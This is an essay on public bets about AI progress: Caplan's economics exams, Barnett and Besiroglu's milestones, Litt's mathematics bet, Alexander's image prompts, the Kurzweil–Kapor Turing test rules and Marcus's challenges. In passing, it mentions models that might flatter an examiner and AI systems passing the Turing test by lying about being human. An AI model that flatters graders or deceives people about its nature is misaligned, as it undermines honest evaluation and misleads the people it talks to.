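After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Collin Gray, one of Caplan's readers, gave it the exam on which ChatGPT had not impressed Caplan. Caplan gave it 73 out of 100 in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. The cutoff for an A was 60, and 73 would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. He at first suspected that the model had been trained on his blog post, which included the suggested answers, but knowledgeable friends assured him that it hadn't.

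Barnett had separately given GPT-4 the same exam and marked it at 66. The model's answers differed between the two attempts. When asked whether bad credit markets would make a selfish person keener to stay in education, it answered "false" for Caplan and "true", the correct answer, for Barnett. Both times it failed to explain why licensing car mechanics should raise their wages. On the two longer questions, Caplan awarded 32 points out of 40 and Barnett 17. The comparison is rough because they were marking different answers, but Caplan seems to have been at least as generous as Barnett, even though he had bet on a low score.

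Caplan then tried an exam from a new course with no past papers. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he reported a score of 74 out of 90, the highest in the class, and compared himself to Doubting Thomas. This result made it much harder to attribute the first A to leaked answers or luck. Some readers objected to the marking. GPT-4 had lost five out of 15 points on a question about universal basic income, partly for failing to say that the real purpose of an experiment would be to convince believers that the policy was misguided. One reader said that Caplan was deducting points for disagreeing with his politics. Another wondered whether future models would learn to flatter the examiner, and the bet's terms don't specify whether Barnett may tell the AI who that will be.

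Caplan announced his surprise immediately but kept the bet open, because he still gave himself a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck. If GPT-4 had a 90% chance of an A on each exam, it would fall short of five As, and Caplan would win, about 11% of the time. This calculation treats the exams as independent, which is not quite right because the same man sets and marks them all. The difference between winning and losing is $1,000, so the chance was worth $100 to $150 to him. He also remarked that inflation was eroding the value of what he would have to repay, though if the terms already allowed for expected inflation, only unexpected inflation would help him.

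As of late 2026, Caplan appears to have neither conceded nor held the formal test on six exams, so the bet remains open. Models have improved enormously since GPT-4, and his chance of winning now probably depends more on how the exams are marked than on an AI's ability in economics.

### What went wrong with the base rate

Caplan took the bet because he believed that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. He also thought that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. He didn't list the technologies he had in mind or say how he had counted them, so the 95% figure is an impression.

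The 95% figure, even if right, is about whether technologies live up to their promoters' claims. He bet on whether a program would improve from a D to an A on a midterm in six years, and a program could do that while still disappointing investors. A more relevant base rate would have been how fast language models had been improving on written tests. By Barnett's account, they had gone from incoherence to a D in ten years.

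A base rate is also only a starting point. Suppose Caplan began with a 5% chance that AI was one of the exceptions, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that a program able to earn a D on a university exam is ten times as likely to appear if AI is an exception as if it isn't. The odds then become 10 to 19, or about 34%. The factor of ten is invented, but any factor above one would have raised his estimate. Caplan treated the D as further reason for doubt because he was comparing ChatGPT with Tabarrok's claims about it, not with the abilities of programs a few years earlier.

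A reader objected at the time that anyone who applies this base rate will always predict failure, will be right at least 95% of the time, and will miss every transformative technology until it is too obvious to ignore. This is a good argument against using the base rate to identify breakthroughs, but it doesn't show that the rate is wrong. Even if 95% of technologies disappoint, AI may be among the 5% that don't. Caplan took roughly this view after GPT-4's first A, writing that "Base rates have clearly failed me" and calling the software the exception that proves the rule.

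Caplan had more reason to rely on the base rate when predicting AI's effect on the economy. Another comment under the original post pointed out that passing exams has little economic value, and that a task such as writing marketing copy or film scripts would have been a better test. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a separate bet between Barnett and Caplan on world output.

### Seven milestones

Barnett had been the sceptic nine months before he challenged Caplan. In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%, and urged the leaders of the effective altruism movement to raise the alarm. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, another researcher of AI trends, called this strongly overstated in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that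 can do most of what people can.) They offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven milestones would be reached. They asked for even odds for a deadline of January 1, 2026, and 3-to-1 odds in their favour for January 1, 2030.

The table lists the milestones, along with what Barnett thought of each when he went back over the list.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
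| A training run with more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or on hardware costing $1 billion | Computing was doubling every six months, fast enough to lose them this one |
| Above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
| Above 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the test's checks |
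| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably loads and unloads a dishwasher at nearly human speed | Probably right to doubt it |
| Tesla's self-driving software making fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

They took great care over the resolution criteria but less over whether the milestones were difficult. The robot had to handle at least ten dishes with an error rate below 1%, and if the parties disagreed about a demonstration, they would email its first author. They would price the training run at the lowest rate among three cloud companies and adjust for falling hardware costs in whichever way favoured the other side.

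Two people accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's offer. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 deadline. For the second bet to make sense to both sides, Helm-Burger had to think the chance of two or more milestones by 2030 was above 75%, and Barnett and Besiroglu had to think it was lower.

Several readers complained that the offer didn't contradict the post it answered, since someone could give dangerous AI a 30% chance without giving two of the milestones a 75% chance. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be imminent should consider them much more likely. He was baffled that someone could expect AGI soon but not a robot that could wash dishes. The original poster answered that an AI could become dangerous through software engineering alone, without learning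 to drive or handle objects. Others said that giving two such milestones even odds by 2026 already implied fairly rapid progress. Barnett disagreed because he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and changing the economy. He had chosen benchmarks partly because people with different views of takeoff could all bet on them.

The structure of the bet also worked against him, because the odds could favour his opponent even if each milestone was unlikely. If each of the seven had a 25% chance and they were independent, there would be a 56% chance of at least two happening, and he would lose the even-money bet. But they were related, because faster progress in AI would make most of them more likely. If the only possible outcomes had been all seven or none, his chance of losing would have been only 25%.

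Barnett began to doubt his position that summer, when a Google model scored above 50% on MATH. He had known the test mainly from the hard examples people quoted, but when he downloaded the problems, he found many that an ordinary mathematics program could solve. He also noticed that the earlier record of 6.9%, which had made the test look very hard, came from a version of GPT-2, a small model that was already old. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, which were the break-even probabilities at the odds he had accepted.

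In November 2022 he wrote that he would probably lose. He conceded on March 16, 2023, two days after GPT-4 came out. He didn't think he had lost yet, but he expected that he could now win only on a technicality, and he wanted to pay promptly. Besiroglu did not concede until December 23, 2023. Both men paid. One of the winners accepted the money on condition that he could return it if events unexpectedly turned out in the losers' favour, and promised to spend it on equipment for AI safety research.

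The even-money bet would have gone against them anyway. Two milestones were enough to decide it, and by the end of 2025 models had passed 90% on MATH and won Olympiad gold. A reader who returned to the list in 2025 judged that all the benchmark and mathematics milestones had been met, but not the robot and Tesla ones. That judgement may be generous on MMLU, since the terms required 80% on each of its 57 subjects, and a high average such as GPT-4's 86.4% doesn't show that every subject reached 80%. Barnett had been right to expect trouble with the physical tasks, but they made up only two of the seven milestones.

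A comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gives two reasons for the failure. The commenter is almost certainly Barnett, because he says "we'll lose" and refers to the retrospective Barnett had just written. He thought his timelines had simply been too long, and he hadn't realised that, extrapolating from past trends, they should expect to lose unless progress slowed down a lot. He and Besiroglu both studied AI trends for a living, and the trends he cites in the retrospective were available when they offered the bet. He wrote in the retrospective that he was surprised so few people had taken it. One reader suggested that some people on the forum might not believe in short timelines as strongly as they said.

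After conceding, Barnett said that if AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, his median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025. If it meant radically transforming the human condition, the date had moved from about 2070 to 2047, which was still much later because regulation, war and other obstacles could cause delays. Most of this change had taken place by January 2023, when he challenged Caplan. He had therefore learned from the first bet before he made the second, which a count of his wins and losses would not show. After GPT-4 came out, he lost one bet and became the strong favourite in the other.

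### Litt's bet on research mathematics

Besiroglu also changed sides. By March 2025 he had co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. That month he offered a bet to Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who had been making fun of predictions that AI would soon do everyone's job. Litt thought AI would probably do high-quality research in the next couple of decades, and Besiroglu thought it would be sooner. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750. To expect a profit at those odds, Litt had to be more than 75% confident of winning, and Besiroglu only more than 25%.

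Besiroglu (2025) gave the bet's terms when he opened a prediction market on it, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. Litt would judge whether, by March 2030, the best AI models could write number theory papers as good as those *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal, was publishing in 2025. The AI would get no detailed mathematical guidance and could spend up to $100,000 on computing per paper, a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician write one.

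Litt said in the comments that the bet was meant as a proxy for whether AI had become better than top mathematicians at research. The AI would therefore have to be able to succeed repeatedly, though he said that a single autonomous proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis should also count. He wasn't sure what should happen if AI wrote excellent papers in some parts of number theory but not others. He intended to favour Besiroglu if the situation was unclear, even though he was the judge and had $750 at stake.

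One trader argued that if Besiroglu won, rapid self-improvement in AI would probably be under way by then. *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year, so at $100,000 each an AI company could match its annual output for $4 million. For $400 million it could produce a hundred times as much, which the trader guessed would be worth more than all the mathematical research people do in a year. Another trader thought an AI could more easily write an *Annals* paper by disproving a conjecture, since one clever counterexample may be enough.

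Litt's forecasts changed quickly over the next year and a half. When AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, he asked in a comment quoted by Willison (2025) whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not". He pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview from January 2026, he said the open problems that AI had solved so far were at about the level of a medium or easy Olympiad problem. A month later, in a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he said he expected to lose the bet.

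In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI's disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set on the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers said he would recommend it to *Annals* without hesitation, according to a news report cited in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026). It was a disproof, as the second trader had suggested, but it wasn't in number theory, and a single result didn't show that the AI could produce them repeatedly. OpenAI announced ten more results on August 1. Litt had conceded by early August, less than 18 months into a five-year bet.

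He told Be Giant that the event he had bet against "still has not happened", but that he expected it very soon. He thought he had been wrong about how AI would get there, as well as how fast. He had assumed a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models did excellent work only in a small part of mathematics. He had also thought they lacked abilities they would need, but some were easier to acquire than he expected, and the models could make up for others with their superhuman knowledge. Besiroglu may therefore have won on a narrower kind of ability than either man had in mind in 2025.

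The proofs that followed in the autumn made Litt's concession look sensible, though each would have been open to dispute under the original terms. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company used around 10,000 agents and had a proof within 88 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours, which the bet's $100,000 would have covered only if each cost about 11 cents or less. The problem is also not in number theory. But Litt wrote that month, in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), that AI systems were "autonomously resolving major open questions", and that existing ones could produce fairly high-quality results for a few dollars.

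The Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory, was proved in November. It was Litt's own example of a result that could settle the bet alone, but he had asked for an autonomous proof, so the bet would still have needed a ruling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, credits both Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Alpöge, and treats the size of Alpöge's contribution as an open question. Litt's rule for unclear cases would probably have given Besiroglu the win. Sixteen months before the proof, Litt had said that such a proof wasn't clearly on the horizon, and he wasn't unusually pessimistic. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, noted that a week before the announcement forecasters still expected it in 2035.

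## Why do bettors dispute who has won, and which rules prevent it?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Litt avoided arguments about their bets by conceding early. In September 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, announced that he had won a three-year bet on AI image generation after three months. Professional raters disagreed with his marking, and he had to retract the claim. He didn't win until June 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, then accepted the result but disputed Alexander's interpretation of it.

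In 2022 people argued about whether the pictures met the criterion, and in 2025 they argued about whether the criterion measured the ability the bet was meant to test. Bettors can prevent most arguments about whether a criterion has been met by writing it carefully, but it may still measure the wrong thing.

### Five pictures

In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw most things but was weak at compositionality, which means arranging parts correctly in a whole. When Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside it, he got roughly the right shapes and colours in the wrong arrangement.

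Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems. A commenter, Vitor, thought that truly solving them was "AI-complete", or as hard as building an AI with general human ability, and offered to bet. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander explained why he had accepted. Marcus had published a list of simple prompts that the language model GPT-2 got wrong. Alexander gave nine of them to a later version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right. He expected image models to overcome their mistakes in the same way as they got bigger.

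According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the two men agreed to test the best image model available on June 1, 2025, on five prompts:

- Stained glass: a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth.
- Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat.
- Digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail.
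- 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick.
- Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

The model would draw ten pictures for each prompt and pass if at least one was right in every detail. Alexander could choose the model, and to win he needed it to pass three of the five prompts. The loser would pay $100. Gwern, the researcher who had commented on EfficientZero, would settle any disagreement about the result.

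Allowing ten tries per prompt helped Alexander a great deal. Suppose a model draws each scene correctly only 5% of the time. With one try per prompt, it has about a 0.1% chance of passing at least three prompts. With ten tries, it has a 40% chance of passing each prompt and a 32% chance of passing at least three. If Alexander could test four such models and keep the best result, his chance would be 79%.

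He tested four models that September, with help from people who had access to them. By his own count in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Google's Imagen passed three prompts and its PARTI passed two, plus a third on the eleventh try. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion passed none. Google didn't allow Imagen to draw people, so he replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. He admitted that his robot farmer was only "sort of" a farmer but counted its hat in its favor.

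Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected to the hat, the bell and, most of all, the robots. Image models tend to put a top hat on a man even when the prompt puts it on a cat, but they don't tend to do this with robots, so replacing the man with a robot may have made that prompt easier. The same change probably made the farmer prompt harder. Nobody could say whether the altered test favoured Alexander or Vitor.

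The data-labelling company Surge AI then asked ten of its raters to judge the Imagen pictures. Only the cat clearly passed, with nine of the ten accepting its best picture. They split five to five on the llama, because the supposed bell looked like a globe and the robot might have been holding it. None of them saw a farmer. Surge also asked raters who hadn't seen the prompts to guess them from the pictures. Nobody mentioned lipstick, a farmer or a cathedral. Hiding the prompts is a good check, because someone who knows that a picture should contain a farmer will look for reasons to see one.

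Alexander retracted his claim, and Edwin Chen, who ran Surge, became the unofficial judge. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), forecasters gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Chen in 2023, but none did. Chen (2024) reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that DALL-E 3 fell one prompt short of winning and that none of Midjourney's 50 pictures was right.

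| Test | Model | Who marked it | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | Surge AI | 0 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander and Gwern | 5 |

DALL-E 3 came closest to a third pass on the astronaut prompt. In one picture, the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut. In another, the astronaut held the fox, but people who described the picture without seeing the prompt thought the red thing at the fox's mouth was a tongue or a cherry. Some traders in prediction markets on the bet were furious with Chen, and one insulted him by name.

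Imagen 3 would have won Alexander the bet in December 2024 by his own marking. He couldn't reach Chen to confirm it, so he decided to wait for the deadline. On June 1, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won. The colour of the basketball had counted against Imagen and DALL-E 3, and some readers thought GPT-4o's was orange too. Gwern was willing to call it red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, but Alexander would have won without that scene because the other four passed.

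Vitor conceded but complained about how Alexander had treated him. Alexander had slightly changed the terms to suit the models' limitations, claimed victory, retracted the claim, apologised for it and claimed victory again, all without consulting him. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander admitted that this was bad behaviour and apologised. The agreement to use Gwern as judge did not prevent this, because it applied only if the two men disagreed, and in 2022 Alexander announced the result before finding out whether they did.

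### Marcus's objection

Marcus first criticised the bet after the 2022 announcement, in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* (Marcus, 2022). He complained that Alexander had written his own five-question exam, allowed ten attempts at each question, tried several models and reported the best. He recommended an existing test called Winoground, which has 1,600 items. A model has to match pictures to captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "plants around a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb around plants". People got about 90% right, and the models tested did little better than chance. In *Open Thread 242*, Alexander accepted that Marcus had some useful points about how sure to be after five examples, and said he had claimed only "some evidence" that ordinary progress would be enough.

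Alexander was less cautious in 2025, when he began his victory post by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality". In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus replied that Alexander had proved a modest claim about five prompts but acted as if he had proved a much larger one. Marcus thought it had always been a "stupid bet", because a company can train a model on any known set of prompts without giving it the general ability. The five prompts had been public for three years. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a stage with five figures, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. He offered Alexander a harder bet, predicting that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

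Alexander answered that he had already dealt with most of this. His own post ended with a picture GPT-4o couldn't quite draw, of a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper in its hands and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. On contamination, he said it was trivial to show that GPT-4o could handle new prompts of about the same difficulty. A reader of Astral Codex Ten had proposed one, a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit that wore eyeshadow, and found the picture convincing.

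The new prompts are a reasonable answer to the worry about training on the old ones, though a few examples that readers happened to try can't replace a proper test. Marcus is still right about the word "master", because the terms required as few as three correct pictures out of fifty, which is far short of mastery. But GPT-4o did much better than the terms required, getting all five scenes right on the first try. A model that drew each scene correctly half the time would do that only 3% of the time, so GPT-4o was probably quite reliable at scenes of this size.

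Marcus and Alexander therefore agreed about most of the facts. GPT-4o could usually arrange a few objects as a prompt described but made mistakes when there were too many. Marcus attributed this to inherent limitations of language models. Alexander compared it to a person trying to draw a long description from memory after hearing it once, and expected the errors to disappear when models learned to draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue. The five prompts were too short to show whether Marcus or Alexander was right. The results do count against Vitor's stronger claim, unless he would say that GPT-4o hadn't "truly" solved the problem, and the bet's terms don't define what "truly" means.

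### Caplan's bet on the European Union

Alexander's criterion was easier to meet than the claim he later attached to it. Caplan nearly lost a bet because of a similar gap between its terms and the larger question, on which events had supported him. The commentator Mark Steyn had cited a prediction that the European Union would collapse by 2020 and called it "rather cautious". On Econlib in 2008, Caplan offered him a bet. Under its terms, Caplan pays $100 if any member country with more than 10 million people "officially withdraws" before January 1, 2020, and otherwise collects $100. Steyn accepted, and so did Caplan's fellow blogger David Henderson.

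A week before Britain's June 2016 referendum on EU membership, Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that a majority for leaving would not be enough for him to concede his bet. He would concede if the EU removed Britain from its list of members or the British government officially announced a unilateral withdrawal, and he offered to accept an arbiter if anyone objected. After Britain voted to leave, one reader commented under the post that Caplan had lost, and another replied that the bet was about whether Britain left, not whether it intended to. Steyn declared victory, and several friends advised Caplan to concede.

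Caplan refused. He had written "officially withdraws" in 2008 to cover a long period of limbo, and he had repeated his reading before he knew how the vote would go. But his clarification created a new uncertainty, because Steyn could have argued that Britain's formal notice to the EU in March 2017 that it would leave was an official announcement of withdrawal. Steyn did start to celebrate on television in anticipation of his $100.

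Britain left the EU on January 31, 2020, thirty days after the deadline. In Econlib's *I Win My EU Bet* (2020), Caplan admitted that he had been lucky, but pointed out that the EU had not come close to collapsing. He also wrote that he had spent far too much time over two years worrying about his perfect record, and that he would remember this before he bet again.

In *Steyn on Our EU Bet*, Caplan quotes Steyn's concession. Steyn said he had assumed the bet was about what voters wanted, whereas Caplan had foreseen that politicians and officials could delay the result. Steyn paid the $100, which he said Caplan had won "fair and square".

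Readers of Bet On It still disagree about whether Caplan won on a technicality. One argued that a loss for Caplan would have been the technicality, because the real question was whether the EU was about to collapse. Another thought that the departure of one large member was a very bad proxy for collapse and that both men had accepted it out of overconfidence. Caplan had offered generous terms to tempt Steyn. Henderson, who as far as Caplan knew had made no extreme predictions about the EU, noticed this and took the other side. He could win if a large member left, even if the EU did not collapse, and he came within a month of doing so.

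### Causes and remedies

Bettors can also dispute the result when the terms leave the counting to them, as happened in another of Caplan's bets. Bet On It's *I Win My French Terrorism Bet* describes a $50 bet with Raphael Franck, a French-Israeli professor, on whether riots and terrorism would kill at least 500 people in France between 2008 and 2018. Caplan counted 265 deaths. Franck added the 150 deaths from the Germanwings airliner that its co-pilot crashed in 2015, which would bring the total only to 415. He also counted almost everyone killed by the French police as a rioter, so the result depended on whom the police had killed and why. Caplan regretted not naming a data source and an arbiter at the start.

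| Cause of the dispute | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Vague terms | Caplan and Franck hadn't said who counts as a rioter | Name the data source and rule on some borderline cases in advance |
| An interested judge | Alexander marked Imagen's pictures himself | Appoint an outside judge and a substitute, and let only the judge announce a result |
| An unclear deadline | Steyn counted the vote, Caplan the departure | Say exactly which event must happen before the date |
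| Selective attempts | Alexander tried four models and claimed the best score | Fix the model and the number of tries, and publish every result |
| A proxy that comes apart from the claim | Britain left, but the EU didn't collapse | Use several measures, keep some test questions secret, and write down what each result would show |

Vague terms are hard to spot because each side knows what it meant. Some of Surge's raters pointed out that a man "looking at a cat wearing a top hat" might be wearing the hat himself. The economist Ben Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill tried to catch such problems early when they negotiated a bet on economic growth. Moll (2026) lists clauses about rebounds from recessions and about counting only humans in "per capita". A date can be ambiguous too, as Christiano and Yudkowsky found with "by 2025".

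A judge should have no stake in the outcome and has to be available. Chen was independent and strict, but Alexander couldn't find him when he needed a decision. Litt judged his own bet and planned to favour Besiroglu in unclear cases. Alexander's bet on the origin of COVID was settled differently, by a poll of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446*, the bet was on whether two years of new evidence would lead them to favour a laboratory leak, and Alexander won $250,000 in 2026. He kept the terms secret so that they wouldn't influence the poll. Because his opponent was also anonymous, outsiders couldn't check the bet while it was running. The result also depended on the superforecasters' opinion about the virus's origin, which could be wrong.

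Proxies are the hardest problem because bettors usually fix vague wording by making it more specific, which tends to move the bet further from the question they care about. "The EU will collapse" is vague, but the clearer "a member with more than 10 million people officially withdraws" describes a different event. Bettors can instead let a judge consider the larger question, as Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage did when they gave a jointly chosen panel broad discretion. They then have to trust the panel's judgement, and neither side can be sure beforehand how it will rule on a borderline case. Secret test questions avoid some of this difficulty. If Gwern had written five more prompts of similar difficulty and revealed them only on June 1, 2025, Marcus could not have objected that the models might have trained on them, and the marking would have been no vaguer than before.

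### The rules for a Turing test in 2029

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, wrote the most elaborate rules of any well-known AI bet. In 2002 Kurzweil bet Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges hold typed conversations with people and a computer and try to identify the computer. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) set the stakes at $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

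Turing didn't say how long the conversations should last or how expert the judges should be. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (Kurzweil, 2002) fills in these details. Each bettor appoints one member of a committee, and those two choose a third to represent the middle ground. If either bettor is unavailable, the foundation appoints someone to represent his views, using an essay he wrote in 2002 as a guide. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know even by reputation. Each judge interviews the computer and each foil for two hours. A trial therefore includes 24 hours of interviews, and a session, which must have at least three trials, includes at least 72.

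The computer has to pass two tests. First, it must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Second, each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the foils. If the judges rank it 2, 3 and 3, for example, its median is 3, so it passes the second test if at least two foils have medians of 3 or lower. The ranking stops the computer from winning if the judges call everyone human but still find it the least convincing.

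These rules address most of the causes in the table. Neither bettor controls the committee. Kurzweil may call for early sessions, but he has to pay for them, and the foundation needn't hold more than two before the final one in 2029. This limits how many chances he has to win. The two men can change the rules only if they find them inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intention.

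The rules still have gaps. They don't specify how many of the three trials the computer must pass. The number could matter even for a computer that imitates people perfectly. If each judge knows that one candidate is a machine and guesses which, the computer will fool at least two judges only 84% of the time. The definition of a human is also dated. It excludes anyone whose intelligence has been "enhanced" by machine intelligence, including an external computer, so a strict reading could rule out every judge who uses a chatbot at work. The committee will have to use its discretion on both points, despite how detailed the rules are.

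Kurzweil's bet with Kapor is still open. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance on the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). Traders gave him 60% that year in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which pays out only when the foundation announces the result. Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, reported that two language models had convinced people they were human, but that doesn't settle the bet, which has its own committee, judges and ranking test.

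A commenter on the Manifold market *AGI When?* thinks that Kurzweil should lose under a literal reading of the rules, because nobody will train an AI to lie as much as the test requires. The rules allow candidates to invent their life histories, and companies generally train their models not to pose as people. But the models in Rao's report passed as human, and Kurzweil needs only one developer willing to build a system for the test.

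Such detailed rules take money and time to carry out, and they depend on an institution surviving for 27 years. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, wrote that the foundation's betting site never really caught on and should wind down. The rules also tie the bet to the Turing test, which has lost much of its standing. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a Cambridge research centre, notes that AI researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds that even people who agree that language models have passed it disagree about whether passing is a sign of intelligence. Kapor and Kurzweil may still avoid the procedure. The commenter on *AGI When?* suggested that Kapor might concede if he decided that AI could pass, even if nobody had built a system to try.

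## What do Gary Marcus's bets test?

Marcus called Alexander's image bet stupid because a company could train a model on five known prompts. His own bets cover much broader abilities, from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-level discovery. Since 2022 he has repeatedly challenged Elon Musk to bet on forecasts of human-level AI, but Musk hasn't replied. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage accepted a bet on whether AI will be able to do eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027. That bet is a good test of Brundage's very confident view of AI progress, but a poor one of Marcus's main claim that AI won't become generally intelligent without new ideas.

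### The offers to Musk

At the end of May 2022 Musk tweeted that he would be surprised if artificial general intelligence hadn't arrived by 2029. The next day Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. He defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence that is about as resourceful and reliable as a person's, or more so. Since nobody could settle a bet on that definition, he adapted five tasks from a list he had written with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them in 2029:

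- watch a film and explain what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by talking to someone who isn't an expert
- translate arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

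The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake, and other experts soon brought the pot to $500,000, but Musk didn't respond. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that Kevin Kelly of the Long Now Foundation had offered to host the bet next to the one between Kurzweil and Kapor. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said he was happy with Marcus's definition of AGI.

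He might well have won. In January 2025 forecasters gave AI a 96% chance of doing at least three of the five tasks before 2030, according to figures shown beside Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. They gave 99% to the novel and 90% to the proofs. In June 2024 Marcus had added a note that a single system must do all three, because three separate systems would obviously not be general. If an opponent had accepted the offer in 2022, they could have objected to this change, but nobody had, so Marcus was free to make it.

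In April 2024 Musk made a bolder forecast, that AI would probably be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against it. The investor Damion Hankejh then offered to raise the stake to $10 million, and Marcus passed the offer on to Musk in another open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. The letter gave no way to measure "smarter than any one human". *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, a separate essay, lists things Marcus thought AI wouldn't be able to do by the deadline, though he allowed that it might manage some of them but not all.

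Musk didn't take this bet either, and he would probably have lost it. A yearly review of forecasts, *2025 in AI predictions*, graded his prediction "mostly false", but added that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge. With $10 million at stake, the two sides would have had plenty of grounds to dispute the outcome. On August 31, 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) noted that Musk had in effect postponed his date by two years. Marcus offered him another bet, for $1 million, and again got no reply.

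### The terms of the bet with Brundage

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there, most recently as senior adviser on its readiness for AGI. He and Marcus published the terms of their bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on December 30 of that year. They took the tasks from Marcus's earlier lists but left out cooking and other physical tasks, because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics and neither man wanted the result to depend on hardware.

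| | Task | Whose ability it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary adults |
| 2 | Answer questions about a new novel, going beyond the literal text | Ordinary adults |
| 3 | Write short biographies and obituaries as good as those in *The New York Times*, without obvious fabrications | Ordinary adults |
| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adults |
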